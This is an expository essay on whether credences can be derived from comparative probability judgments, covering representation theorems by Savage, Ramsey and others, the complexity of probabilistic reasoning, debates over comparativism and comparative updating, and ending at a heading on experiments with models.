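
A set of probability functions can represent a person who has no view on some comparisons. She finds X at least as likely as Y exactly when p(X) ≥ p(Y) for every function p in the set, and she has no view when some functions give X the higher probability and others give Y the higher probability. If Konek's game-show contestant accepted everything that her two judgments imply, the set of all functions with a ≥ b ≥ c would represent her comparisons. Across this set, the first door's probability ranges from 1/3 to 1, the second's from 0 to 1/2 and the third's from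 0 to 1/3. Some of these functions make the first door likelier than the other two combined and others make it less likely, which matches her lack of an opinion on that comparison.

Konek reports an extension of finite cancellation that, together with three simple requirements, such as ranking nothing below the impossible event, is necessary and sufficient for some set of probability functions to represent an ordering. Suppose a person judges Xᵢ ≽ Yᵢ for every i, and the list of all the Xs and k copies of W is balanced with the list of all the Ys and k copies of V. Then she must judge V ≽ W. The contestant violates this condition with the balanced lists (first, "second or third") and (second, "first or third").

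An ordering doesn't determine a unique set of credence functions, just as it doesn't determine a unique function. The credence functions (a, b, c) with a ≥ b ≥ c form a triangle with corners at (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). A comparison holds throughout the triangle exactly when it holds at all three corners, so these three functions alone yield the same comparisons as the infinite set.

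### Reference events

The most direct way to narrow the range is to compare a proposition with events whose probabilities are already agreed. If one of 100 tickets will be drawn and the person finds them all equally likely, each must have a probability of 1/100, because the probabilities sum to 1. The probability of drawing one of the first 40 is then exactly 0.40. Niiniluoto proves the general result in *A Note on Fine and Tight Qualitative Probabilities*: an ordering built from n equally likely atoms fits only one probability function.

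A tester can now find someone's credence in A by bisection, which halves the remaining range with each question. The tester first asks whether A is more likely than a draw from the first 50 tickets. Suppose the whole exchange goes like this:

| Number of tickets | Her answer about A | Remaining range for p(A) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | less likely | 0 to 0.50 |
| 25 | more likely | 0.25 to 0.50 |
| 37 | more likely | 0.37 to 0.50 |
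| 44 | less likely | 0.37 to 0.44 |
| 41 | less likely | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| 39 | more likely | 0.39 to 0.41 |
| 40 | more likely | 0.40 to 0.41 |

Seven comparisons are always enough to narrow a probability to an interval of width 0.01, because seven halvings can separate up to 128 possibilities and there are only 100 intervals. A thousand tickets would require ten comparisons, and a million would require twenty. If seven more comparisons showed that B was between 0.35 and 0.36, then C would have to be between 0.23 and 0.25 because the probabilities sum to 1, so no questions about C would be needed.

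The method assumes that she finds the tickets equally likely. It also assumes that her comparisons are transitive, since the tester never asks about the other 93 possible numbers of tickets. The draw does not have to be independent of the power cut, because the calculation uses only the tickets' own probabilities. One careless answer can make the final result wrong. If she had wrongly said that A was more likely than 50 tickets and answered everything else as before, the search would have ended between 0.50 and 0.51. Starting again with a different number of tickets would reveal such an error.

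She must also be able to compare A with every number of tickets. She may find A likelier than 35 tickets and less likely than 45 but have no view about the numbers in between. Further questions cannot narrow that interval, and its width shows the tester how imprecise her belief is. Forcing her to answer would narrow the interval without showing that her belief was that precise.

### Savage's ever finer partitions

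Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) derives exact probabilities from a person's preferences, without using a lottery with known odds. Gaifman and Liu's *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* (2018) summarises the system as consisting of states of the world, consequences, acts that assign a consequence to each state, and an idealised agent's preferences among acts. The agent's preferences among bets on events determine her ordering of those events.

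Savage's axioms, like de Finetti's, make this ordering complete, transitive and quasi-additive. The additional precision comes from a continuity axiom. Under this axiom, whenever she prefers one act to another, she can divide the states into finitely many events, each so unlikely that changing either act's consequence in any one of them would not reverse her preference. For bets on events, this means that if X is more likely than Y, X is also more likely than Y combined with any one of these small events. She can therefore split any event she does not regard as practically impossible into less likely parts, and split those parts again.

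The probabilities are then unique for the following reason.

1. For arbitrarily large N, she can divide the states into N cells that are almost equally likely, in the sense that no r cells together are likelier than any r + 1 cells.
2. Take any probability function that fits her ordering. Averaged over all groups of r + 1 cells, the probability is (r + 1)/N, so at least one such group has no more than that. No group of r cells can then have more than (r + 1)/N. By similar reasoning, none can have less than (r − 1)/N.
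3. For any event X short of certainty, line up the cells and find the r for which X is at least as likely as the first r cells but less likely than the first r + 1. The probability of X must lie between (r − 1)/N and (r + 2)/N.
4. This interval has width 3/N, which shrinks towards zero as N grows, so only one number can lie in all the intervals.

Ten coin tosses could supply 1,024 cells, which would make the interval less than 0.003 wide. Savage also shows, without a separate cancellation axiom, that a probability function fitting the ordering exists. The five-cause ordering that refuted de Finetti's conjecture does not satisfy Savage's axioms, because its five atoms cannot be divided further.

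Niiniluoto corrected Savage's original proof, and the correction concerned two conditions on the ordering. An ordering is fine if, for every event more likely than the impossible event, the states can be divided into finitely many events that are each no likelier than it. An ordering is tight if two events count as equally likely whenever adding any event more likely than the impossible one, however slightly, to either of them would make it at least as likely as the other. Together, the conditions guarantee a probability function that matches the ordering exactly. Fineness alone guarantees only a function that never reverses a comparison, but might give two events the same number when the person finds one likelier.

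This precision requires the person to have a complete ordering of infinitely many events, including long sequences of coin tosses combined with causes of a power cut. Her choices must also obey quasi-additivity, and many people's choices do not. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. People often prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". Adding yellow to both sides reverses their preference, so no probability function fits their choices if we read each preference as a judgment of likelihood.

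### Ratio judgments

A few ratio judgments can fix credences as precisely as infinitely many comparisons. If the person with three causes also judges that A is 1.6 times as likely as C and B is 1.4 times as likely as C, then 1.6c + 1.4c + c = 1, so her credences in A, B and C must be 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. With n atoms, n − 1 independent ratios are enough. Rougher judgments also narrow the possible range. If she judges only that A is at least one and a half times as likely as C, the lower limit for A rises from 1/3 to 3/8, and the upper limit for C falls from 1/3 to 2/7.

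One can state ratios as comparisons of sums, without fractions. "A is twice as likely as not-A" means that A is exactly as likely as not-A counted twice. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Existence of a Unique Measure Strictly Agreeing* (Suppes and Zanotti, 1976) develops this idea by ordering sums of events, where a sum counts how many of its events occur. For example, a travel agent might expect more of her customers to go to Hawaii than to Acapulco, without having an exact estimate for either.

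They impose five axioms on the ordering of sums. The ordering must be complete and transitive, place the certain event above the impossible one, and place nothing below the impossible one. Adding the same sum to both sides must never change a comparison, and any difference, however small, must outweigh any other if repeated enough times. From these axioms they derive a unique probability function, much as one measures length by laying rods end to end. The rods determine every length up to the choice of unit, and here the certain event is the unit.

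The addition axiom is stronger than quasi-additivity because it also applies to events that can occur together. Adding up the four judgments in the five-cause example as they stand produces the contradiction without any coins. A representable ordering of events always extends to an acceptable ordering of sums, but if many probability functions fit it, it extends in many ways. The additional judgments select one of these extensions. The method therefore assumes that the person has views about sums or ratios, and philosophers disagree about whether degrees of belief have ratios.

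### Ramsey's route through preferences

Frank Ramsey's 1926 essay "Truth and Probability" starts from people's choices instead, because he doubted that they could tell by introspection how strongly they believe something. Simple bets are a poor measure of belief because people may not value money in proportion to its amount. Suppose each sum is worth its square root to someone with no other money, and her credences in A, B and C are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. She would accept 16 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if A is true, since √0.16 = 0.40. For the same bets on B and C she would accept 12.25 and 6.25 cents. These prices put A, B and C in the right order, but in dollars they are the squares of her credences.

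Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey’s Representation Theorem*, reconstructs how Ramsey separates beliefs from desires in four steps.

1. **Find an even chance.** Look for a proposition, such as that a coin lands heads, whose truth doesn't matter to her in itself. Offer her a dollar if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, or the same prizes the other way round. If she is indifferent, her credence in heads must be 1/2, because any other credence would make her favour one of the offers.
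2. **Compare differences in value.** Let u(X) be how much she values X. She weakly prefers "W if heads, Z if tails" to "X if heads, Y if tails" exactly when u(W) + u(Z) ≥ u(X) + u(Y), or equivalently u(W) − u(X) ≥ u(Y) − u(Z).
3. **Build a scale of value.** Give nothing a value of 0 and a dollar a value of 1. She finds 25 cents for certain exactly as good as a dollar if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so 25 cents gets 0.5. Repeating the procedure gives 6.25 cents a value of 0.25, about 14.1 cents a value of 0.375, and about 19.1 cents a value of 0.4375.
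4. **Read off the credence.** Find a prospect Z that she finds exactly as good as "X if A is true, Y if not". Her credence in A is then

   (u(Z) − u(Y)) / (u(X) − u(Y)).

For the bet on A, X is a dollar, Y is nothing and Z is 16 cents. Four midpoints place the value of 16 cents between 0.375 and 0.4375, and further midpoints narrow the range toward 0.40. Her credence is unique even though the scale of value is not, because multiplying every value by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, leaves the fraction unchanged.

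Ramsey's method assumes that a person values an uncertain prospect at the average of its outcomes' values, weighted by her credences. Ramsey called the underlying theory a "useful approximation to the truth", and Bradley notes that Ramsey offered little justification for it. The method also requires that her preferences be complete and transitive, and that there be a prospect midway in value between any two prospects.

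Two further assumptions concern propositions. Bradley requires only that the truth of what Ramsey called an ethically neutral proposition make no difference to how the agent values other propositions. No proposition can be irrelevant to every conditional prospect, because whether A is true matters to "a dollar if A". To prove that the resulting credences are probabilities, Ramsey needed to assume that for every value there is a possible world with that value in which A is true, and another in which A is false. Bradley finds this inconsistent with the rest of Ramsey's framework. He assumes instead that, for any two propositions, adding some further circumstance to the first would make it exactly as desirable as the second. He finds this plausible because how good something is depends on the conditions in which it comes about.

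### From comparisons to polynomials

The judgments used so far differ in how much arithmetic they involve. Ibeling and colleagues study this by comparing formal languages. In the simplest, people can only compare single propositions and combine these comparisons with "and", "or" and "not". The additive language also lets them add probabilities. Other languages include statements about independence, evidence or conditional probabilities, and the richest allows any polynomial, meaning any combination of sums and products.

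The additive language can distinguish any two probability functions. For example, if A has a probability of 3/5 in one and 2/3 in the other, we can choose a fraction between them, such as 5/8. A counted eight times then exceeds the certain proposition counted five times under the second function but not under the first.

Comparisons alone can leave important questions open, including whether one proposition is evidence for another. The three probability functions below, all from Ibeling and colleagues, rank every combination of A and B in the same order.

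| A and B | Only A | Only B | Neither | p(A) | p(A given B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23/36 | 6/36 | 6/36 | 1/36 | 0.806 | 0.793 |
| 25/36 | 5/36 | 5/36 | 1/36 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| 27/36 | 4/36 | 4/36 | 1/36 | 0.861 | 0.871 |

Learning B lowers the probability of A in the top row, leaves it unchanged in the middle row and raises it in the bottom row. So even a complete ordering may not determine whether someone should become more or less confident of A on learning B.

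Conditional comparisons, such as "A given B is more likely than C given D", settle this question but still don't always fix the numbers. Three incompatible propositions could have probabilities of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.65, or of 0.12, 0.19 and 0.69, and every conditional comparison would be the same. Statements about products of two probabilities distinguish these two probability functions, and statements about polynomials in probabilities distinguish still more.

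Sometimes, though, conditional comparisons fix a probability exactly. Suppose someone judges "A and B" exactly as likely as its negation, and A given B exactly as likely as B. The first judgment gives p(A and B) = 1/2, and the second gives p(A and B)/p(B) = p(B). So p(B)² = 1/2, and p(B) = 1/√2, or about 0.707.

This number is irrational, so no urn with finitely many equally likely tickets could reproduce the judgments. Bare comparisons and sums never require an irrational probability, because they amount to linear inequalities with whole-number coefficients, and such inequalities have a rational solution whenever they have any solution. An urn can therefore reproduce any consistent statement in either language.

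### How hard it is to check consistency

Ibeling and colleagues also ask how hard it is to decide whether any probability function satisfies a given statement. This can be difficult even for bare comparisons, because there can be so many atoms. Fifty logically unrelated sentences produce 2⁵⁰ atoms, or more than a quadrillion combinations of true and false, so a linear program with one unknown per atom would be far too large.

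The consistency problem is NP-complete for bare comparisons and sums. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the problem's length, and an NP-complete problem is one in NP that is as hard as any other in the class. The consistency problem is in NP because any satisfiable statement has a short solution, which gives positive probability to at most as many atoms as the statement has symbols. It is as hard as any other problem in NP because it includes a standard NP-complete problem, deciding whether a logical formula can be true, since a formula can be true exactly when it could be more likely than a contradiction.

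Adding independence makes the problem complete for the existential theory of the reals, the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. This is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and researchers conjecture that it is harder. To see why independence matters, suppose that each of n unknown numbers x corresponds to an event of probability x/2n. Joining incompatible events with "or" then adds their probabilities, and joining independent events with "and" multiplies them. With both operations, judgments about events can encode any polynomial equation.

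The same holds for statements that B makes A likelier, for conditional comparisons in general, and for the full polynomial language. Some researchers had recommended independence statements as a compromise between sums and polynomials, but by this measure they are as hard as the full language. Conditional comparisons are easier when both sides have the same condition, as in "A given C is likelier than B given C". Multiplying both sides by p(C) turns this into a comparison of "A and C" with "B and C", so the problem remains NP-complete.

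### Where the boundary lies

Forbidding explicit addition does not reduce complexity, and it makes the rules of reasoning harder to write down. Comparisons alone require an infinite list of axioms, whereas with addition, six are enough beyond the basic principles about order and logic. Seven more axioms cover multiplication and give a complete system for polynomials.

Ibeling and colleagues conclude that the distinction between additive and multiplicative reasoning is firmer than the one between qualitative and quantitative reasoning. If the conjecture about complexity is right, reasoning with conditional comparisons such as "A given B is likelier than C given D" is harder than reasoning with statements such as "A is twice as likely as B", even though the first kind contains no numbers and only the second looks quantitative. Addition doesn't make a language numerical either, since its rules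 remain valid if the "probability" of an event is a string of identical letters, adding means joining strings, and being likelier means having a longer string.

The boundary concerns inference in the hardest cases. People may still find conditional comparisons easy to make, and a tester with a short list of judgments about ten atoms may have little trouble on either side of the boundary.

### A gap in the theory of conditional comparisons

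For bare comparisons, finite cancellation characterises the orderings that fit a probability function. Researchers have long credited Zoltan Domotor with the corresponding 1969 theorem for conditional comparisons on finitely many events, which Konek cites in his survey. But Ibeling and colleagues find a step in Domotor's proof that appears to need further justification.

Domotor first removes the conditions. "A given B is at least as likely as C given D" means that

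p(A and B) × p(D) ≥ p(C and D) × p(B),

so the task is to represent an ordering of products. His axioms include one version of finite cancellation for sums and another for products. By the same method as for bare comparisons, he obtains a table with a number for each pair of atoms, and adding up entries in the table gives the right order. But the table must also be a multiplication table, in which each entry is the product of two atoms' probabilities. Domotor appears to argue that any table with the right order has this form.

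Ibeling and colleagues show that this is false with two tables for two atoms:

| | Pair (1, 1) | Pair (1, 2) | Pair (2, 1) | Pair (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication table | 1/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 9/16 |
| Other table | 1/12 | 3/12 | 3/12 | 5/12 |

Probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4 produce the multiplication table, but no probabilities produce the other table. In a multiplication table, the first entry times the last must equal the product of the two middle entries, and in the other table 1 × 5 does not equal 3 × 3. Yet all the relevant products are in the same order in both tables.

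The counterexample refutes a step in the proof and leaves open whether the theorem is true. Domotor's axioms might still guarantee that at least one table with the right order is a multiplication table. Ibeling and colleagues prove that the axioms guarantee this when there are two atoms, but leave larger cases open. In the refuted step, Domotor relied on a result from geometry without stating it, and Ibeling and colleagues could not trace the article he cited for it.

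A tester can still check a particular list of conditional comparisons without knowing the right axioms. Each comparison becomes a polynomial inequality. A theorem called the Positivstellensatz shows that either some real numbers satisfy all the inequalities or there is an algebraic certificate that none do. Motzkin's theorem gives the same kind of result for linear inequalities.

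## Philosophical arguments over which kind of belief is basic

A ranking of propositions by confidence that fits one probability function usually fits many others. A person may have definite credences that her comparisons don't fully reveal, or she may have only the comparisons, in which case the choice among the fitting functions is a matter of convention, like the choice between inches and centimetres.

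### Comparativism

Comparativists hold that a person's credences depend entirely on her comparisons, so two people who make the same comparisons cannot differ in their credences. The view has roots in John Maynard Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) and in de Finetti's work of the 1930s. B. O. Koopman, whom Ibeling and colleagues quote, wrote in 1940 that comparisons express "the primordial intuition of probability" and that numbers are a mathematical construct derived from them under very special conditions.

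Konek lists several reasons for putting comparisons first. People often have no view about which of two claims is likelier, such as that copper will pass one price or that nickel will pass another. Incomplete evidence may even require these gaps in opinion, in which case a person with a precise credence in everything is acting as if she had information that she lacks. These are good reasons to doubt that everyone has a single precise credence function, but they don't establish comparativism, because a set of probability functions can also leave two claims unranked. Comparativists must still show that comparisons explain what credences are, rather than the reverse.

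### What makes one belief twice as strong as another?

People say that they are twice as confident of one thing as of another, or much more confident. It is not obvious how an ordering of propositions by confidence could make such claims true. Squaring someone's credences, for instance, preserves their order but changes their ratios. One might conclude that ratios depend on an arbitrary choice of scale, and that comparativists have to treat claims about them as meaningless.

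That conclusion is hasty, because the same reasoning would imply that there are no ratios of length. One plank is twice as long as another if it is as long as two copies of the shorter plank laid end to end. Surveyors could use a scale on which laying planks end to end corresponds to multiplying their numbers. The longer plank's number would then be the square of the shorter one's, but the plank would still be twice as long.

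Joining incompatible events with "or" can play the same role in measuring belief that laying planks end to end plays in measuring length. Someone is twice as confident in X as in Y if she finds X as likely as "Y₁ or Y₂", where Y₁ and Y₂ exclude each other and each is as likely as Y. This remains true when her credences are put on a different scale. Konek points out that replacing each credence p with eᵖ turns the addition rule into a multiplication rule without losing any information. On that scale, the number for a credence of 0.40 is the square of the number for 0.20.

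The philosopher Orri Stefánsson uses this idea to defend comparativism. If the ordering has enough structure, for example because it satisfies a continuity axiom like Savage's, it contains enough equally likely events to make ratios meaningful. Gaps between events can also be compared in size. The gap between X and Y is the event that one must add to Y to make it as likely as X, and the more likely that event is, the larger the gap.

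Suppose the person with three possible causes of a power cut can also compare them with a draw from 100 equally likely tickets. She finds A as likely as drawing one of a given 40 tickets, B as likely as one of 35 and C as likely as one of 25. Forty tickets make eight groups of five and 25 make five, so she is 8/5 times as confident in A as in C. A and B differ by five tickets and B and C by ten, so the gap between B and C is larger.

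Without the tickets, she ranks only eight propositions, no two of them equally likely. She has no copies to join together, so this account gives her no exact ratios. The probability functions that fit her ranking limit some ratios but don't settle which gap is larger. If her credences in A, B and C are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the gap between B and C is larger than the gap between A and B, but if they are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, it is smaller. Stefánsson's reply therefore works for someone who ranks many equally likely events but explains very little about someone who makes few comparisons.

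### Same order, different choices

A comparativist could accept this result and say that someone with few comparisons has no exact ratios of confidence. Edward Elliott, a critic of the view, argues that this leaves too much behaviour unexplained. His main example concerns one person at two times, but two people in the power cut example illustrate the same point. Ann has credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 in A, B and C, and Beth has credences of 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16. They rank all eight propositions in the same order. Someone offers each of them a bet that wins a dollar if the cause was B, loses two dollars if it was C and pays nothing if it was A. Ann expects to lose 15 cents and Beth expects to gain 4 cents.

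If Ann consistently refuses such bets and Beth consistently accepts them, the natural explanation is that Beth is more than twice as confident in B as in C and Ann is not. A comparativist cannot give this explanation if the two women make exactly the same comparisons.

The comparativist can answer that the ranking alone would not produce such firm choices. Konek discusses a principle on which someone who finds X at least as likely as Y should be willing to take a bet that wins a dollar if X is true and loses a dollar if Y is true. She should also accept any package of such bets, at any stakes, but her comparisons give her no reason to accept anything else. The bet on B against C is not such a package. Across the probability functions that fit the ranking, its expected value ranges from a loss of 33 cents, when all three causes are equally likely, to a gain of 50 cents, when A and B each have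 a probability of one half. Someone with only this ranking would have no settled preference between accepting and refusing the bet.

So if Ann and Beth have settled preferences, they probably make other comparisons too, perhaps with lottery tickets. This answer is plausible for people who are used to thinking about odds. But Elliott only needs it to be possible for someone to have Beth's dispositions without ever comparing the causes with a lottery. It is hard to decide whether this is possible, because being disposed to accept bets at some odds and refuse them at others is very close to making such comparisons.

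Additional tickets don't help with another of Elliott's cases, in which someone thinks that nothing deserves complete certainty. She is 99% confident of logical truths and 1% confident of contradictions, and she squeezes all her other credences into the range between. The squeezing doesn't change her ranking, but it does change her choices. She would rather have $90 than a bet that pays $100 if a particular logical truth holds and costs $1,000 if it does not, because the bet is worth only 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = $89 to her.

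Her choice looks senseless if we treat 0.01 as her name for zero, as a comparativist might, because the calculation of expected value, once adjusted to the new scale, again predicts that she will prefer the bet. Elliott concludes that a proposition can be at the bottom of someone's ranking without her having zero confidence in it. The example is stranger than the one about Ann and Beth, since few people bet on contradictions. It is also more damaging to comparativism, because the problem remains however we enrich the ordering.

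The analogy with length also fails for people who reason badly. Suppose someone considers 201 events equally likely. The events fall into a group of 100 and a group of 101, and no two events in the same group can both happen. She judges R as likely as at least one event in the first group happening, and also as likely as at least one event in the second group happening. By the copying rule, she is both 100 times and 101 times as confident in R as in any one of the events. Elliott thinks she can still have definite degrees of confidence that would be evident in her choices. He prefers a Ramsey-style explanation, in which the ratios come from the role beliefs play in preferences.

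One could hold that comparisons determine credence only together with preferences, or with judgments about what is evidence for what. This would distinguish Ann from Beth, but it would give up the claim that comparisons alone are enough, and the additional facts would have to explain the ratios.

### Three accounts of what a credence is

Whether comparisons are enough also depends on what credences are for. Konek distinguishes three accounts, each of which identifies a person's credences by their function.

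On the measurement-theoretic account, which Koopman held, credences are a numerical record of comparative beliefs. Any numbers that preserve the order of those comparisons can represent them, including squared probabilities. If someone's only opinion about A is that it is more likely than not, then "70% confident" and "90% confident" describe the same state of mind.

In a pluralist version, the numbers must also represent other attitudes, such as judgments about what is evidence for what, which a ranking can leave open. In Konek's example, someone judges that the results of two blood tests are independent. A probability function that treats one result as evidence for the other doesn't fit her attitudes as a whole, even if it fits her ranking.

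On the decision-theoretic account, credences record the prices at which someone would buy and sell bets. Suppose an urn holds ten balls, of which between three and seven are black, and a bet pays £10 if a black ball is drawn. Someone with no further information might pay at most £3 for the bet and ask at least £7 to sell it. A single credence would require the two prices to be equal, so a set of probability functions describes her better.

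Konek's own account, epistemic interpretivism, treats credences as estimates of truth values, which are 1 for true propositions and 0 for false ones. A person's credences are the estimates that make the best sense of her comparisons, even if she has never made any estimates herself. For example, a grandmother might judge from her aching bones and the behaviour of her cows that rain this evening is more likely than not. If a reasonable set of estimates supports all her comparisons, those estimates count as her credences, even though she formed her opinions another way.

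The account also covers people whose comparisons fit no probability function. Suppose someone is certain that one of two causes was responsible but finds each of them no likelier than the impossible proposition. The best estimates must keep her order and otherwise come as close as possible to being probabilities. If we measure closeness by squared distance, the best estimates are 1/3 for each cause and for the impossible proposition, and 1 for the proposition she is certain of. For the person with three causes, infinitely many probability functions fit her ranking equally well. Epistemic interpretivism therefore doesn't give her exact ratios either, unless she has further attitudes that narrow the choice.

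### Objections to building credences from comparisons

Many philosophers have tried to infer from comparative beliefs that rational people have probabilistic credences. They argue that a rational person's comparisons satisfy certain axioms, and that by a theorem such as Scott's, any comparisons that satisfy those axioms fit a probability function. Alan Hájek objects that even if a person can be described as having such credences, the description may be false. By the same reasoning, he says, one could explain a person's preference by saying that most of the voodoo spirits inside her favour it, and conclude that rational people must contain warring spirits. Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg raise the same problem, as does Titelbaum.

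Konek replies that the argument needs an explicit account of what credences are and a proof that the function supplied by the theorem fits that account. On the measurement-theoretic account the proof is easy, because the function only has to preserve the order of a person's comparisons. But on that account, saying that someone has a credence of 0.40 conveys nothing beyond her comparisons.

Meacham and Weisberg also object that real people violate the axioms, so the theorems may not show whether real people have credences at all. Konek answers that the strong axioms are needed only for credences that are probabilities. Some set of numbers respects all of someone's comparisons as long as no chain of "at least as likely" judgments leads from X to something that she finds likelier than X. He also suggests that people might satisfy even the stronger axioms by simple methods, as a baseball player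 catches a ball by keeping it centred in view, without calculating its path.

Another worry is that the argument defines credences as whatever the theorem supplies, which is only probabilities, and so makes its conclusion trivial. Konek points out that all three accounts allow credences that are not probabilities. Showing that rational people's credences are probabilities still requires defending the axioms.

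In a harder case, a blow to the head makes Sherlock Holmes more confident that Moriarty is in London but leaves all his comparative beliefs unchanged. On the measurement-theoretic account, his credences have not changed. Konek replies that the critics either have a different account of credence in mind or are assuming that Holmes estimates truth values directly, which a pluralist can allow. The pluralist reply seems right, but it treats estimates as a separate attitude, so comparative beliefs are no longer the only basis for credence.

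Meacham and Weisberg also ask how comparisons within each person's mind could explain differences between people. Ashan takes an umbrella and Bilal doesn't, although both think rain more likely than not. The obvious explanation is that Ashan is more confident of rain. Konek suggests that Ashan may find rain as likely as drawing a black ball from an urn in which 99 of 100 balls are black, while Bilal finds it as likely as drawing one from an urn in which 51 are. This explanation works if both have opinions about urns, the same condition the comparativist needed for Ann and Beth.

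### Why should an ordering obey the axioms?

The best-known arguments for probabilistic credences concern numbers. Suppose someone prices bets on B, C and "B or C", in dollars, at the squares of 0.35, 0.25 and 0.60. She would buy the bet on "B or C" for 36 cents and sell the bets on B and C for a total of 18.5 cents. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so she is certain to lose 17.5 cents. But as Konek notes, this is a problem only if her credences are prices. If they only record an order, she has no reason to trade at those figures. A comparativist therefore needs arguments that apply to the comparisons themselves.

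Thomas Icard has given a pragmatic argument of this kind, based on the money pump, a series of trades that each look attractive to someone but together leave her poorer. For example, suppose someone's beliefs follow the five-cause ordering that refuted de Finetti's conjecture, and she holds four one-dollar bets, on {4}, {2,3}, {1,5} and {1,3,4}. She thinks {1,3} is more likely than {4}, so she will pay a cent to exchange the first bet for one on {1,3}. For the same reason, she will pay a cent each to exchange the others for bets on {1,4}, {3,4} and {2,5}. Each cause appears equally often in the old and new lists of events, so her new bets always pay the same total as her old ones, and she has lost four cents.

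Icard's result, as Konek reports it, is that if bets and comparisons match in the way described above, someone avoids a sure loss exactly when some probability function respects all the comparisons she makes. She can meet this condition without comparing everything, so the game-show contestant is safe from sure loss despite the gap in her comparisons. Showing that she ought to fill the gap would require a different argument, which Konek does not supply.

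Accuracy arguments appeal to truth, whereas Icard appeals to money. On these arguments, an ordering is flawed if some alternative would be at least as accurate in every possible case and more accurate in some. For example, anyone who ranks "X and Y" above X risks ranking a falsehood above a truth, since X can be true when "X and Y" is false. The reverse ranking avoids this risk, because X is true whenever "X and Y" is.

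Branden Fitelson and David McCarthy have used arguments of this type to defend requirements on comparisons. According to *Comparative Learning* (Eva 2023), these requirements are significantly weaker than fitting a probability function. One is that the ordering should fit a Dempster–Shafer belief function. Such a function spreads a total weight of 1 over sets of possibilities, and the belief in X is the total weight of the sets wholly inside X. If all the weight is on the set {B, C}, belief in B and belief in C are both 0, but belief in "B or C" is 1. Belief functions can therefore violate quasi-additivity. Judging by these two arguments, the case for the full set of comparative axioms depends more on avoiding losses than on accuracy.

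### Learning from evidence

The axioms apply to comparisons at a single time. Eva asks how someone should revise them after learning for certain that a proposition E is true, and defends a rule called comparative conditionalization:

X is at least as likely as Y after learning E if and only if "E and X" was at least as likely as "E and Y" before.

After learning E, a person should rank X and Y in the same order as she previously ranked "E and X" and "E and Y". People who update probabilities in the standard way already follow this rule, because their new probabilities are p(E and X)/p(E) and p(E and Y)/p(E), and dividing both by p(E) preserves their order. Eva argues that the rule is also reasonable for someone who has no probabilities. Suppose someone in a windowless room thinks that rain with thunder is likelier than sun with thunder. If a loudspeaker announces that there is thunder and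 she concludes that sun is now likelier than rain, she has made a mistake, even though she used no numbers.

The argument for comparative conditionalization rests on the principle that if X and Y both entail E, learning only E should not change how someone compares them. For example, Falmouth and Redruth are both towns in Cornwall, so learning only that Alice is in Cornwall should not change which of the two someone thinks she is more likely to be in. Eva proves that comparative conditionalization is the only rule that always satisfies this principle, given three weak conditions on the ordering, one of which is that nobody should find a proposition more likely than something it entails. The proof doesn't assume that the ordering is complete or that it fits a probability function.

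A similar argument for numerical credences needs a stronger assumption. Suppose someone with credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 in causes A, B and C learns that the cause was not A, and this evidence favours neither B nor C over the other. If that means the ratio of their credences should stay the same, as in standard updating, the new credences are about 0.58 and 0.42. If it means both credences should rise by the same amount, they are 0.55 and 0.45. Both answers rank B above C, as the comparative rule requires. Eva concludes that the relevance argument is stronger for comparisons than for numbers, but does not claim that comparisons are the more basic kind of belief.

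The rule applies only when someone learns a proposition with certainty, not, for example, when she learns only that X is more likely than Y. The person considering three causes of the power cut can use the rule to rank B and C after she rules out A, but not to work out how much more confident in B she has become. For that, she would need to compare B with something whose probability stays fixed, such as a particular result in an unrelated ticket draw.

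### Are comparisons easier to make?

One practical argument for starting with comparisons is that they are easier to measure. Patrick Suppes wrote in 1994 that "individuals can realistically be expected to make such judgments in a direct way", but that they cannot when the comparison has to be quantitative. This is plausible for many everyday questions, but judgments that are easy to make and stay the same when the question is repeated can still be incoherent.

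The conjunction fallacy is the clearest example. In one experiment, people read a description of a woman called Linda, and many judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. They make this comparison without using numbers, and it still conflicts with de Finetti's axioms. Under those axioms, "teller and not feminist" is at least as likely as the impossible proposition. Adding "teller and feminist" to both sides makes "teller" at least as likely as "teller and feminist", which contradicts their judgment.

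People who judge "teller and feminist" likelier than "teller" are also a problem for the comparativist account of ratios. "Teller" is made up of two incompatible parts, "teller and feminist" and "teller and not feminist", so if the first part is likelier than the whole, the second would need a negative probability. Yet it seems that one person who makes this mistake could be slightly more confident in the conjunction than in "teller", while another is much more confident in it.

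People's choices in Ellsberg's urn example, where 30 of the 90 balls are red, are harder to interpret. They prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but adding yellow to both bets reverses that preference. This violates quasi-additivity only if they are expressing comparisons of likelihood, and they may just be cautious about unknown odds. Suppose someone's credences form a set of functions that all give red a probability of 1/3 and give black anything from 0 to 2/3. If she values each one-dollar bet at the most she would certainly be willing to pay for it, she will pay about 33 cents for red and nothing for black, but 33 cents for red or yellow and 67 cents for black or yellow.

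| Bet | Lowest probability in the set | Highest probability in the set | Most she would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 33 cents |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 | nothing |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 67 cents |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 | 33 cents |

Ranking the bets by these prices gives the choices Ellsberg described, even though she has no view on whether red is more likely than black. A tester would be wrong to infer such a view from her choice of bet.

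The prices in the last column also form a Dempster–Shafer belief function, with a weight of 1/3 on red and 2/3 on the set of black and yellow. Ellsberg's choices therefore satisfy the weaker requirement that Fitelson and McCarthy defend, even if we read them as comparisons. The conjunction fallacy violates that requirement, because a belief function never gives a proposition a lower value than one that entails it.

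## Experiments that ask models which answer they are surer of

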